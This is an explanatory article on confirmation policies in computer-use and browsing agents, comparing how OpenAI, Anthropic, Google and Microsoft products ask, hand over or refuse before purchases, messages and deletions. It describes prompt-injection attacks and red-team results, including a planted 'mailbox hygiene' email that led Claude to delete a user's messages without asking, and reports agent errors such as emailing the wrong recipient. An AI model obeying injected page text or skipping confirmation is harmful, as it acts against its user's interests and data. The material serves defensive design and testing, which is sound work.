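# How computer-use and browsing agents ask for confirmation before consequential actions

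## What computer-use agents do and the ways they can stop

A computer-use agent is an AI system that operates a browser or a whole computer for a person. Browsing agents are computer-use agents that work only inside a web browser. The person makes a request in ordinary language, such as to order a week's groceries or clear out an inbox. The agent carries it out through the same websites and programs the person would have used, by reading the screen or page and then clicking, typing or running short scripts. An agent that makes a mistake may have bought the wrong thing, written to the wrong person or emptied the wrong folder, whereas a chatbot's mistake is a wrong sentence that its reader can ignore.

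Consequential actions, such as purchases, messages and deletions, change something outside the agent's workspace and may be harmful or hard to undo. Developers write a confirmation policy that sets out which actions the agent may take alone, which it must ask about, which it must hand to the user and which it must refuse. However, if the agent stops before every click, the user has about as much work as before.

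### The action loop

Underneath, an agent is a model running in a loop with some ordinary software. OpenAI's *Computer use*, a guide for developers from the company behind ChatGPT, sets out the arrangement. The model chooses what to do, and the software around it, which engineers call a harness, works the mouse and keyboard. One turn of the loop goes like this:

1. The harness sends the model the user's request.
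2. The model returns one or more actions, and the harness inspects them.
3. The harness performs the actions in order.
4. The harness takes a new screenshot and sends it to the model.
5. The two repeat this until the model returns no more actions. Whatever text it returns then is its final answer, or a message handing the task back to the user.

The first turn is often just a request for a screenshot. Operating a screen this way takes special training. According to the *Operator System Card* (2025), OpenAI's report on the product's testing and safeguards, the company used examples to teach Operator, its first agent of this kind, to read screens and click accurately. It then used reinforcement learning (training by reward) to teach the model to reason, correct errors and cope with unexpected events.

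A computer-use agent has a short list of possible actions: click, double-click, scroll, type, wait, press a key, drag, move the pointer and take a screenshot. It has no separate action for paying or sending. The harness receives the same click instruction, with different coordinates, whether the click enlarges a photograph of a shoe or buys the shoe. A rule such as "ask before paying" therefore requires something to recognise from the screen what a button will do, since there is no payment command to watch for. In ChatGPT agent, Operator's successor, this is mostly left to the model, which OpenAI trained to ask permission before actions with real-world consequences, according to *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025).

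Batches and scripts make consequential actions harder to recognise. In the preview version of OpenAI's developer tool, each reply from the model contained one action. In the current version, a reply can contain a batch of actions, which the harness runs before it takes the next screenshot, so any outside check on a purchase has to happen before the batch starts. The OpenAI guide also describes agents that write and run short scripts to operate a page, which is faster on long jobs and suits repetitive work. One script can repeat an action many times, so a single approval may cover many actions.

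The model can stop itself by returning a question instead of an action, which halts the loop until the user answers. A separate system can also stop it. Operator ran alongside a monitor that paused the agent when it detected a suspected attack on the screen. In Muse, the personal agent Meta launched in 2026, a second agent named Sentinel must approve each of Muse's actions before it reaches the internet, and it asks the user when needed, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026).

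Operator's monitor checks for prompt injection, which is text that an attacker puts in a page, email or file to make the agent follow someone other than its user. For example, a shop's page might contain invisible instructions to send the user's private data to a stranger. The agent has to read the page to do its work, so the model may treat that text as an instruction and comply.

### One purchase from search to checkout

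OpenAI's policy for Operator separated the task (the user's goal) from the actions that lead to it. In its example, the task was buying a pair of shoes, and the actions were searching online, going to the retailer's checkout page and completing the purchase. A real order has more steps, and they differ a good deal in what they commit the user to. Suppose a user asks for black running shoes in size 42 for under 100 euros.

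At first the agent only reads. It searches, opens listings, compares prices and perhaps looks up the shop's return terms. If it does this badly, the user loses some time, but nothing outside the agent's workspace has changed and no one owes anything. Reading still carries some risk, because injected instructions reach the agent through what it reads.

Next, the agent prepares the purchase by selecting the size, putting a pair in the basket and opening the checkout page. This changes what is stored on the shop's website, but the user can still empty the basket and leave. Similarly, the user can delete a drafted email before the recipient sees it.

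Under the OpenAI guide, typing sensitive data into a form already counts as transmitting it. This is sensible because a web page can collect what is typed before anyone presses a button. The delivery form, where the agent enters a name, street address and telephone number, is the step most easily mistaken for preparation, because no order exists yet. The purchase therefore has two points of commitment, one for the user's personal data and a later one for the money. If the shop requires an account, a login comes before both, which raises the question of who types the password.

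Finally, the agent presses the button that places the order, which spends the user's money. If the shoes are the wrong ones, the user has to return them and wait for a refund. The agent may have taken dozens of actions to read pages and prepare the order, but very few of its actions bind the user, so it is practical to stop at those and let the rest run.

### The responses open to a designer

The simplest way to handle a step is to let the agent take it without asking, and the user learns of it afterwards or by looking at the screen. Any usable product lets the agent search and scroll this way.

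With pre-approval, the agent also continues without pausing, but it relies on permission the user gave earlier, in the original request or in a plan. If a user writes "log in to my account at this shop", the agent need not ask again when the login page appears. In November 2025, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, added plan-based pre-approval to its browser extension. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome Release Notes* (2025), once the user approves a plan, Claude carries out the whole workflow within it without asking for permission. How far an agent can rely on earlier permission depends on how specific it was. "Buy me some running shoes" authorises a purchase, but it does not settle which pair, from whom or at what price.

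Confirmation is a pause in which the agent describes its next action and waits for the user to allow or refuse it. For the shoes, the agent would name the pair, the total and the delivery address, then press the button itself if the user said yes. A clarifying question can look similar on the screen, but an agent asks "Which size?" to get a missing detail and "Shall I place this order for 89 euros?" to get approval for an order it is ready to place. An agent can be good at asking for missing details and poor at asking for approval, or the reverse.

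In a takeover, the user performs a step, usually entering a password, and then returns control to the agent. Takeover differs from confirmation in who acts and in what information the model receives. While the user controls ChatGPT agent's browser, OpenAI does not collect or store what the user types, so the agent can work in a logged-in account without receiving the password.

A designer can also require the user to watch. In OpenAI's watch mode, the agent runs on sensitive sites only while the user keeps the page open and stays active. On email sites, for instance, Operator paused when the user became inactive or moved to another page. Watching doesn't involve a confirmation question, so it protects the user only if they notice a mistake in time, which is getting harder as agents get faster. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told reporters in September 2026 that the company's GPT-6 Astra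 model fills out forms and moves across web pages "often at superhuman speed" (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*).

The last response is to refuse, which makers have agents do for two reasons. One is to protect other people from the user. OpenAI had Operator turn down an order for regulated chemicals because the request was harmful. The other is to protect the user from the agent's mistakes. OpenAI also had Operator turn down stock trades and banking transactions, which are legitimate, because it judged a mistake there too serious to risk at that stage. Only this second kind of refusal is likely to be relaxed as agents become more reliable.

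An agent can combine these responses. Operator, for example, put email under watch mode and still asked before it sent a message. Whatever the policy, a user of ChatGPT agent can also interrupt it, take over the browser or stop the task at any time, which is a useful safeguard if the user is watching.

### The products, and how capable they are

Anthropic was first, with a test version for developers that it announced in *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024). OpenAI released Operator to a small group as a research preview and replaced it with ChatGPT agent within months. Anthropic's browser extension, Claude in Chrome (also known as Claude for Chrome), was available to 1,000 subscribers at first and to everyone on a paid plan by 18 December 2025. Google and Microsoft have built agents into their own browsers, Chrome and Edge. The AI search company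 Perplexity makes a browser agent, Comet, and later added an agent that works on a virtual computer, in February 2026 according to Forlini. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) and Fried's *Meet OpenAI's "dots"* (2026) give the launch dates of the two newest products.

| Product | Maker | First release |
|---|---|---|
| Computer use (public beta) | Anthropic | 22 October 2024 |
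| Operator | OpenAI | 23 January 2025 |
| ChatGPT agent | OpenAI | 17 July 2025 |
| Claude in Chrome | Anthropic | 26 August 2025 |
| Virtual-computer agent | Perplexity | February 2026 |
| Muse | Meta | 8 September 2026 |
| Dots | OpenAI | 29 September 2026 |

Unlike the earlier products, Muse and Dots are always on. Muse keeps working after the user closes the app and asks for approval when it needs it, for example before sending an email or buying something. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, reported that OpenAI opened Dots to its $20-a-month subscribers on 2 December 2026, and that they can browse, send email and make purchases through the user's connected accounts. Dots also start tasks that nobody asked for. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* describes a dot that notices a price cut on a television the user bought some weeks earlier, checks whether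 the shop matches prices, and begins a refund request once the user approves. The request for confirmation may be the first the user hears of such a task, whereas Operator interrupted jobs that the user had just set and was probably still thinking about.

These agents' performance depends heavily on task length. On OSWorld, a test made up of short desktop tasks, Anthropic's first computer-use model scored 14.9% in October 2024 and the model behind Operator scored 38.1% in early 2025. By mid-2026, Claude Opus 4.8 had reached 83.5% on a revised version. The same model completed only 20.6% of the workflows in *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a harder test by XLANG Lab and its collaborators with 108 workflows that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. A stronger model released since, GPT-6 Astra, averaged 80.6% on LifeVal, OpenAI's own set of 169 everyday tasks such as finding childcare and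 filling in benefit applications, compared with 49.3% for the older GPT-5.2. Those figures come from a summary on a Korean developers' forum, *OpenAI, 사람의 일상 과제를 대신 처리하는 능력을 재기 위한 LifeVal 벤치마크* (2026), whose writer could find no published task list or grading method, so nobody outside OpenAI can repeat the measurement. *EverydayBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), an academic test with a stricter standard, set 77 everyday jobs on the live web and checked whether the finished work was complete, supported by its sources and usable. The best agents passed on 54.55% of the jobs, and the overall pass rate across all 23 combinations of agent and model was 32.30%. These agents ran from a command line and delivered plans, comparisons and files, so the results are only indirect evidence of how well agents can click through a checkout. The failures in *OSWorld 2.0* are the most relevant finding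 for a confirmation policy. The agents handled buttons and menus well enough, but they lost track of constraints, missed information that arrived partway through, and guessed where they should have asked the user.

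## Deciding which actions are risky enough to stop for

Even among the few actions that bind the user, some can do far more damage than others, and a confirmation policy needs a way to distinguish them. When OpenAI released Operator in January 2025, it said it had graded both the tasks users might set and the actions the model might take by how severe the harm to the user or others could be and how easily someone could reverse it. The company drew on earlier launches, internal testing, mock attacks by outside testers, and comments from its legal, security and policy teams.

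OpenAI graded tasks and actions separately because the risk can come from either. Ordering regulated chemicals involves the same searching, form-filling and paying as ordering shoes. If the rules covered only actions, the agent would ask for confirmation and then place the chemical order once the user agreed. Tidying an inbox is a harmless task, but it may involve deleting thousands of messages. OpenAI trained Operator to refuse harmful tasks and to ask before taking risky actions within acceptable ones.

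### Grading four actions

OpenAI published the criteria without the grades, but they are simple enough to apply to ordinary cases.

In its own testing, OpenAI counted a mistake as easily reversed only if the user could fix it within a few minutes. By that standard, an agent should ask for confirmation before even a cheap purchase. Ordering the wrong shoes does little harm, but undoing the order means returning the shoes and waiting for a refund.

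The harm from a misaddressed email depends on its contents. A lunch invitation sent to the wrong colleague is awkward, while a salary list could get someone fired. The sender can rarely recall either one, so nearly all emails score equally low on reversibility. This makes "ask before sending" a practical rule, because the agent doesn't have to judge how sensitive each message is.

The risk of a bulk deletion is harder to judge because many mail services keep deleted messages in a bin for some weeks, while other programs erase files at once. Mistakes are also harder to notice and reverse than when a single message is lost. Someone who loses 4,000 messages may not learn which of them mattered until the service has emptied the bin. Operator asked for confirmation even before deleting a batch of automated notifications.

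A mistaken bank transfer can be both severe and hard to reverse. OpenAI's example of a severe mistake was sending a large sum to the wrong party, who may not give it back. Confirmation will occasionally fail, either because the agent doesn't ask or because the user approves without looking, and a single failure could lose the user a large sum. That is a good reason to refuse bank transfers altogether, as Operator did.

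An agent can sometimes make an action less risky by doing the job differently. In its Model Spec, a public statement of how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) tells the model to prefer steps that are easy to reverse, and to prefer those it can reverse itself over those the user would have to undo. For example, when a user wants old promotional emails deleted and unread newsletters cancelled, the model offers to archive the emails instead and to show the list of newsletters before it unsubscribes from any. For steps that can't be made reversible, OpenAI suggests a backup or a trial run first. A designer who considers only whether the agent should stop may overlook these options, which leave the user with fewer questions to answer. Asking fewer questions is useful because, OpenAI warns, repeated requests over trivial actions could train people to approve everything.

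### Who or what causes the harm

Severity and reversibility measure how bad an outcome would be. A designer also has to consider the cause, because asking the user for confirmation only helps with some causes. For Operator, OpenAI distinguished between harmful requests from the user, mistakes by the model, and websites built to deceive the agent.

Asking for confirmation does not stop a user who intends harm, because that user will simply say yes. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) accordingly lists confirmations as a safeguard against mistakes and prompt injection, but not against harmful requests. For those, OpenAI relies on training the model to refuse and on watch mode, although it is hard to see how close supervision by a user with bad intentions would help.

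Confirmation is best suited to catching the model's mistakes, because the user knows what they wanted and can compare it with what the agent is about to do.

Asking for confirmation is less dependable against deception, because the false information can end up in the question itself. In an example from OpenAI, a user told Operator to check their email, and the inbox contained an attacker's message instructing Operator to fill in a survey. Operator stopped and asked for permission, but it described the message as an email "from you" about a survey "that you requested me to complete". OpenAI presented this as a successful defence, and it did succeed in that the agent didn't open the link, but the user still had to notice that they hadn't sent the email.

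The Model Spec groups the causes a little differently, putting misunderstanding the user and being misled by a third party under misaligned goals and keeping execution errors separate. In one of its examples of a misaligned goal, a user says "clean up my desktop" and the agent deletes every file on it. This grouping is useful for deciding what to ask the user. A short description of the planned action ("delete all 212 files") will usually reveal a wrong goal, but the user can catch a mistyped address only if the question includes the address.

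### The errors in 100 everyday tasks

To find out how often the model made mistakes, OpenAI ran it without safeguards on 100 prompts that resembled the jobs it expected from users, such as purchases and email management. The model made 13 errors that caused some nuisance. Eight of these were easy to reverse, meaning within a few minutes. The other five were to some degree irreversible, or possibly severe:

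- an email sent to the wrong recipient
- email labels wrongly removed in bulk, which happened twice
- a reminder to take medication, set for the wrong date
- the wrong item in a food delivery order

These errors arose from ordinary requests, with no attacker involved, and they show why a policy needs both criteria. The wrong meal costs little, but its delivery can't be undone. The reminder takes seconds to correct, but the user may miss a dose before noticing that the date is wrong. How easily an error can be reversed therefore depends on whether someone notices it in time, and a wrong calendar entry may go unnoticed for longer than a wrong parcel.

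OpenAI estimated that confirmations reduced the risk from such mistakes by approximately 90%. If that estimate is right, the rate of serious errors would fall from one in 20 tasks to one in 200. Someone who gave the agent five tasks a day would still see a serious error about every 40 days, instead of every four.

Both numbers are rough. With five serious errors in 100 prompts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 11%. OpenAI did not explain how it arrived at 90%, but the figure is close to the result of a separate test, in which Operator asked for confirmation in 92% of the cases where it should have. If OpenAI based its estimate on that result, it optimistically assumed that users catch every mistake the agent asks them to confirm. The model is also nearly two years old. Current agents probably make fewer mistakes on tasks this simple, but people now give them longer and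 harder ones.

### The case from prompt injection

Anthropic put more weight on attacks. When it launched the Claude for Chrome pilot in August 2025, it published the results of its own attempts to hijack the extension. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic pilots experimental Claude AI plugin that can take control of Chrome* (2025) reports that the company tried 123 attacks covering 29 scenarios. Without safeguards, 23.6% succeeded, compared with 11.2% with them. The tests used an experimental "autonomous mode", according to BGR's *Anthropic Just Launched A Claude Agent For The Chrome Browser*. On a separate set of attacks designed for browsers, the safeguards cut the success rate from 35.7% to zero.

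In one of the successful attacks, Anthropic's testers planted an email claiming that the user's messages had to be deleted for security reasons. BGR reports that the email called this "mailbox hygiene" and said no additional confirmation was required. Claude read the email while working through the inbox and deleted the user's messages without asking.

If the model that reads the page also decides whether to ask for confirmation, an attacker can try to use text on the page to make it skip that step. At least some stops should therefore depend on something the page can't influence. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes one such stop in Google's Chrome agent, which must get the user's agreement before opening any site on a fixed list of sensitive sites, such as banks and medical portals.

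The pilot figures are better evidence of the danger than of how much confirmations reduce it. Anthropic's safeguards also included permissions for each site, a block on certain kinds of site and new instructions to the model, so the fall to 11.2% can't be credited to confirmations alone. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) called the remaining 11.2% "a catastrophic failure rate" and doubted that such a product was a good idea without complete protection. He also pointed out that Anthropic didn't recommend autonomous mode. This strengthens the case for stopping to ask, because the figures describe roughly the risk a user would face by letting the extension run unsupervised.

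OpenAI's tests from the same period support the same conclusion. After training, attacks on Operator still succeeded in 23% of 31 injection scenarios, down from 62% with no protection. OpenAI's separate monitor for suspicious screens caught 76 of 77 attacks and wrongly flagged 46 of 13,704 harmless screens. OpenAI described confirmations, watch mode and refusals as "speed bumps for potential attackers", a modest claim that is probably accurate. OpenAI reported that ChatGPT agent's model ignored irrelevant instructions on a page in 95% of cases, compared with 89% for the later version of Operator. But when an attack told it to fetch private data and pass it on, it resisted only 67% of the time, down from 75%. Those ChatGPT agent results are for the model alone, without monitors or confirmations.

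### Why the newer injection figures are hard to compare

Anthropic's help page *Use Claude in Chrome safely* now reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.8 succeed less than 0.08% of the time with current safeguards. This rate can't be compared directly with the 11.2% figure because the two come from different tests.

The pilot figure is the share of 123 test cases in which the attack succeeded. The newer figure comes from internal testing that combines attack techniques known to be effective. That description closely matches an automated attacker that Anthropic introduced in November 2025, although the help page does not identify the test. The automated attacker adapts and gets 100 attempts in each test environment, and the published rate is the share of attacks the model encountered that succeeded. Even a very low success rate per attempt can give a persistent attacker a fair chance. If each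 attempt independently had a 0.08% chance of working, an attacker with 100 attempts would succeed at least once about 8% of the time.

The difficulty of the attacks affects the scores even more. Anthropic has since tested its models against stronger attacks supplied by professional testers and reported the results in *Claude in Chrome is generally available*. The table shows how much the scores depend on the test.

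| Test | Model | Attacks that succeed without safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025, 123 cases in 29 scenarios | Claude for Chrome pilot | 23.6% | 11.2% |
| November 2025, automated attacker | Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 1.4% |
| Help page, combined known techniques | Claude Opus 4.8 | not given | under 0.08% |
| Professional testers' attacks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 17.6% | 16.7% |
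| Professional testers' attacks | Claude Opus 5 | 3.8% | 0% |

Opus 4.5 was tested twice with safeguards from November 2025, scoring 1.4% against the automated attacker and 16.7% against the professionals' attacks. The settings differed somewhat, since only the later run let the model reason at length before acting, but most of the gap presumably comes from better attacks. Opus 4.8 shows a similar contrast. VentureBeat reported that in a browser test with professional attackers, the model was hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (April 2026) acknowledged that the industry has no rigorous standard method for comparing how well agents resist such attacks.

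Anthropic ran some comparisons within a single test, and these still provide good evidence of progress. In November 2025, it tested its original launch safeguards and its improved ones against the same automated attacker. With the older Sonnet 4 model, the attack success rate fell from 10.7% to 2.0%. On the harder test, none of the professionals' attacks succeeded against Opus 5 with its safeguards, and 0.3% succeeded against Fable 5, all in low-severity scenarios.

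These results have already changed how often the agent stops. Anthropic says its stronger defences let Claude in Chrome now act without approval for each step, with a second check on its actions. The extension couldn't open financial sites during the pilot, and now it asks first. Even if injection attacks stopped working, agents would still need some confirmations, because the model would still make ordinary mistakes and some decisions belong to the user.

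### Mistakes, missing permission and unwise choices

Google justifies confirmations in Chrome entirely by the risk of error and deception. Parker calls them guardrails against "both model mistakes and adversarial input". Anthropic's reasons are somewhat broader. *Our framework for developing safe and trustworthy agents*, which Anthropic published in August 2025, gives the example of a user who asks an agent to organise some files. The agent deletes what it takes to be duplicates and rearranges all the folders, which is a kind of error because it has misread the request.

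In another of Anthropic's examples, an agent that handles a company's expenses finds that the company is paying too much for software subscriptions. Anthropic says the company would probably want a person to approve before the agent starts cancelling them. The agent may be right about the overspending, but nobody has given it the authority to act on what it found, and better models won't remove this reason for stopping. In 2026, Anthropic made the related point that some gaps in a plan are questions of preference or intent that only the user can settle. For example, an agent can look up a shop's return policy, but not whether the user would rather pay less or get the shoes by Friday.

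OpenAI's Model Spec defines a bad surprise as an unexpected and lasting bad outcome from an action that the user might not have meant to allow. It also covers user mistakes, such as leaving out the word "not" or pasting in a web page without noticing the malicious instructions at the bottom. In those cases, the model should ask before doing anything that could cause harm. OpenAI revised the Model Spec in August 2026, but the main changes concerned other topics (*Model Release Notes*, 2026).

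A slip is different from an unwise choice, where the user says exactly what they mean but may regret it later. The Model Spec comes closest to addressing unwise choices when it compares the model to a conscientious employee, who may "politely push back" on a request that seems to go against the user's interests but should then respect the user's final decision. This allows the agent to give advice but doesn't require it to stop before every doubtful purchase. It also fits OpenAI's wider position. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says the company values human autonomy and does not want its models to choose which instructions to obey based on OpenAI's own view of what is good for society.

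Some refusals might look like exceptions. ChatGPT agent won't gamble for its user, and gambling is a standard example of a choice people regret. The reason may well be legal, though, since OpenAI lists gambling beside trade in regulated goods and doesn't say that it aims to protect gamblers from themselves. Transfers between accounts are also hard to place. OpenAI discussed Operator's refusal of banking transactions under model mistakes, but six months later it listed account transfers under harmful or disallowed tasks and mentioned only their "elevated consequences". That wording leaves the purpose of the refusal unclear, because the consequences of a transfer are serious whether the agent mistypes the amount or the user picks a foolish investment.

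The distinction affects when an agent should ask. Suppose a user wants a non-refundable concert ticket for 400 euros. The agent has good reason to confirm the date, seat and total, because it may have one of them wrong or a page may have misled it. Whether the user can afford the ticket is a separate matter. If the user has already specified the concert, seat and price, and the agent has found exactly that, it has much less reason to ask again. A designer who wanted to slow down impulsive spending could add a waiting period or a monthly limit, but would need a reason other than error, deception or missing permission.

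## Choosing whether to ask, hand over or refuse

Once a designer has graded an action as risky, the agent still needs a way to respond to it. OpenAI's guide for developers who build their own agents sorts 19 kinds of action into three levels: those the user must take over, those the user must confirm when they come up, and those the user can approve in the original request.

### OpenAI's three levels

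OpenAI reserves takeover, the strictest level, for the final step of changing a password and for bypassing a safety barrier in a browser or on a website, such as a paywall or a warning about an insecure connection.

OpenAI gives no reasons for this choice, but they are fairly easy to guess. If the agent set the new password, the model would see it, and an attacker who had hijacked the agent could lock the user out of the account. If the agent asked for confirmation at a security warning, the page or email that led it to the dangerous site might also have influenced how it describes the risk. A user who takes over sees the browser's own warning. These reasons explain the paywall less well, since getting round it mainly harms the publisher. Perhaps OpenAI wants a person to be responsible for that.

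At the next level, the agent must ask immediately before the action, even if the user mentioned it in the original request. This level covers:

- deleting data, whether on the computer or in the cloud
- sending, posting or submitting anything that represents the user to someone else
- confirming a financial transaction
- changing account permissions, sharing settings or lasting access, such as an API key (a code that lets a program into an account)
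- medical-care actions
- installing or running newly downloaded software
- changing system settings, such as the computer's security options or password
- solving a CAPTCHA, the puzzle a website uses to keep out robots
- subscribing to notifications or unsubscribing from them

OpenAI doesn't define a medical-care action. Cancelling an appointment or reordering a prescription would presumably count.

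Pre-approval can cover the remaining actions. If the user's request explicitly allows it, the agent can upload, move or rename files, log in to a site the user asked it to visit, accept a browser's permission prompts, pass an age check, and click through a third party's "are you sure?" warning. It can also enter code the model has written, and send sensitive data for a purpose the user specifically approved. If permission is missing or unclear, the agent asks just before it acts.

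For most of the list, an action needs a new approval if, when writing the request, the user couldn't have known everything they would want to check. "Log in to my electricity account" leaves almost nothing open, so the agent doesn't need to ask again. "Email my landlord about the heating" does call for a new approval, because the agent hasn't written the email yet. Similarly, the total of an order and the exact set of files in a deletion only become clear during the task.

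Suppose a user asks an agent to renew a parking permit and attaches a proof of address. The request can count as permission to log in to the council's website and upload the document. The agent can type the user's address and number plate into the form only if the user specifically agreed to that use. Otherwise, it asks first. It must ask again before it submits the application and pays, so that the user sees the fee beforehand. If the old password has expired and the website requires a new one, the user has to take over for the last step of changing it. Most of the errand still runs without interruption.

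The test doesn't explain every entry in OpenAI's lists. A user who writes "unsubscribe me from this shop's notifications" has given a clear, low-risk instruction, yet the agent must still ask before unsubscribing. Pre-approval is enough for passing an age check, even though that means making a statement about the user to a third party. The user must take over for the final step of a password change, but changing the computer's own password requires only confirmation. OpenAI may have meant the takeover rule to cover only online accounts, but a developer who copied the lists would have to decide which rule applies to the computer's password, and takeover is the safer reading.

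Permission also has to come in the user's own words. OpenAI tells developers that pasted text, uploaded documents and forwarded messages never count as permission by themselves. If a user pastes in a colleague's note that reads "upload the contract to the client portal", the agent still needs the user to tell it to upload the contract.

Agents that don't work through a screen can follow a much simpler rule. Work, an agent from the French AI company Mistral, acts through connectors, which are direct links to services such as Gmail and Slack. According to Mistral's *Safety and approvals*, Work asks before using any function that creates, modifies, sends, posts or deletes something, unless the user has chosen to always allow that function. The rule is easy to apply because each connector has separate functions with names such as "Get Issue" and "Delete Comment", whereas clicks on a web page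 aren't labelled this way.

OpenAI's three levels don't include refusal, which the company handles separately through the usage policies that developers must follow. Its rule on financial transactions makes no exception for bank transfers, which OpenAI's own ChatGPT agent refused to make. A developer building an agent for a company's accounts department may need it to make transfers, and OpenAI probably finds it easier to leave that risk to a business than to accept it in a consumer product.

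### How the products compare

Anthropic draws the lines differently for Claude in Chrome. The 12 November 2026 version of its *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* lists four kinds of action that need the user's explicit permission in every permission mode (the setting for how often the agent stops to ask): changing permission settings, granting authorisations, entering potentially sensitive information, and permanently deleting things. Claude also asks about "protected actions", even on a site where the user has chosen to always allow its actions. This category overlaps with the first list but adds file downloads and leaves out deletions and changes to permission settings.

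Anthropic prohibits other actions even if the user gives permission. Claude may not make purchases or other financial transactions, trade investments, give investment or financial advice, create accounts, or handle sensitive card or identity data. It also may not download files from untrusted sources, modify system files, or complete instructions found in emails or web content. Taken literally, the ban on completing instructions found in emails would stop Claude from working through a to-do list the user had emailed to themselves. Under OpenAI's guidance, an agent that finds suspicious text on a page should stop and ask the user how to proceed.

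Google relies more on handing steps over to the user. *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*, Google's help page for the agent built into its browser, lists three kinds of step reserved for the user: finalising financial transactions, accepting terms of service and creating accounts. Gemini asks for confirmation before it starts a task, sends a message, modifies data, submits a form, schedules an event or opens a site with highly sensitive financial or health data.

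Google offers developers a separate computer-use tool, in which a safety system can mark each action the model proposes as allowed, needing confirmation or blocked. Google's developer guide also includes sample rules that developers can adapt, which are more permissive about money than Google's own browser. Under these rules, the agent can complete purchases, move money and gamble if the user confirms. The rules forbid the agent to accept terms of service or solve a CAPTCHA, but also require it to ask for confirmation before doing so, so it is unclear whether the agent or the user performs the step once the user confirms.

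OpenAI has withdrawn ChatGPT agent, and its *ChatGPT agent* help page now directs users to ChatGPT Work for longer tasks and to a cloud browser that runs on OpenAI's computers. According to OpenAI's *Using site tools in the ChatGPT desktop app*, ChatGPT's current browser tasks require confirmation before sensitive activities, including sharing personal information, making purchases and deleting. The ChatGPT column below gives these current rules where possible, and otherwise the rules for ChatGPT agent at its July 2025 launch.

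| Action | OpenAI's developer guide (June 2026) | ChatGPT (as dated) | Claude in Chrome (November 2026) | Gemini in Chrome (August 2026) | Google's developer guide (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases | Confirm | Confirm (current) | Refuse | Takeover | Confirm |
| Bank transfers and trades | Confirm | Refuse transfers (July 2025) | Refuse | Takeover | Confirm transfers; trades not listed |
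| Messages and posts | Confirm | Confirm emails (July 2025) | Depends on permission mode | Confirm | Confirm |
| Deletions | Confirm | Confirm (current) | Confirm if permanent | Confirm | Built-in safety check |
| Account and access changes | Confirm; takeover for the last step of a password change | Confirm permission changes (July 2025) | Confirm permission changes; refuse to create accounts | Takeover to create accounts | Confirm sharing; built-in check on new accounts |
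| Logins | Pre-approval | Takeover (July 2025) | No general rule listed | Confirm before using a saved password | Confirm |
| Personal data | Pre-approval if specific, otherwise confirm | Confirm (current) | Confirm; refuse card and identity data | Confirm before submitting a form | Confirm |

Surprisingly, sending a message isn't among the actions that now need permission in every mode of Claude in Chrome, although Anthropic's launch rules had Claude ask before publishing anything. In manual mode, Claude still asks before sending a message, as it does for each action. In automatic mode, the default in the newer version of the side panel, an automatic review looks for actions that are unsafe or don't match the request. An email to the right person could pass both checks even if part of it was badly judged. Anthropic advises users to stay close when Claude is sending messages as them, or to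 switch to manual mode, so it evidently doesn't expect the automatic review to catch everything.

Developers also disagree about logins, partly because they have different ways of keeping the password from the model. ChatGPT agent needed the user to take over and type the password. Gemini needs only permission, because Google's password manager can fill in the password without sharing it with Gemini. Anthropic offers a similar arrangement through 1Password. When a password manager keeps the password from the agent, there is less need for a takeover, and a designer can reasonably move logins to a less strict level.

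Google says Gemini in Chrome "may" ask the user to take over and "aims to" ask for confirmation. It also says Gemini could mistakenly complete a purchase without permission, or ask the user to take over a step that it could normally do itself. The entries in the table therefore describe what developers intend.

Microsoft sets some of its rules by website. Its *Considerations for safe agentic browsing* (2025) says the agent in Edge asks permission when it detects a sensitive context, such as email, banking or health. A second model also checks whether a site is relevant to the task. In Microsoft's example, the agent pauses because Wikipedia "might not be related to this action". A web address is easier to recognise than the purpose of a button, but rules based on sites are crude. The agent asks permission even if the user only wants to see a bank balance, and a user who approves once at the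 bank's front page may do so long before the agent reaches the transfer form. Microsoft's *Browse with Copilot* warns that using the agent for purchases or banking could result in unauthorised actions, which suggests that the agent does not refuse both.

The table omits Perplexity, Amazon and Meta because it doesn't draw on their help pages. They may well have detailed rules beyond Muse's requests for approval before emails and purchases. According to a June article in Fortune (2026), Alexa could shop only on Amazon, which restricts the sellers a mistake can involve but still lets Alexa buy things.

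### The disagreement over purchases

OpenAI and Anthropic both started with the rule that an agent should ask before making a purchase. In January 2025, OpenAI's Operator asked before it submitted an order. In August 2025, Anthropic's *Piloting Claude for Chrome* listed publishing, making purchases and sharing personal data as high-risk actions that Claude would ask about. OpenAI has kept the rule, but by 30 August 2026 Anthropic had added purchases to Claude's prohibited actions, where they remained on 12 November.

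The ban's start date is uncertain. *Claude for Chrome*, a third party's summary of what appear to be the extension's internal instructions from late December 2025, lists purchases among the actions that needed explicit permission. The summary may be inaccurate, but if it is right, Anthropic introduced the ban within the following eight months.

Anthropic says only that its prohibitions protect the user. Prompt injection may be the underlying reason, since the launch post warned that attacks could make an agent carry out financial transactions. But the rule became stricter while Anthropic's defences were improving greatly and the measured danger was falling.

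The move towards autonomy better explains the ban on paying. With its general release in August 2026, Claude in Chrome began to act without approval for every step. A user who sees fewer requests is less likely to notice that the agent has chosen the wrong product, and the ban limits the damage. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Anthropic could have put purchases on the list of actions that need permission in every mode, as it later did with permanent deletions. The company may have had a legal or commercial reason that it hasn't published.

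Anthropic's other statements leave some doubt about how firm the ban is. In a 21 November copy of its safety page, Anthropic prohibits stock trading but doesn't mention shopping, and it tells users they remain responsible for purchases Claude makes on their behalf. The statement about responsibility may simply be a precaution in case Claude fails to recognise that a click will complete a purchase.

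For someone buying shoes, the ban may matter less than it seems, because Claude in Chrome works in the user's own browser. It can find the right pair, put it in the basket and leave the checkout page open for the user to press the button, much as in a takeover. The ban would be more awkward in a cloud browser, where the basket is on a remote computer that the user can't reach unless the product lets them take control.

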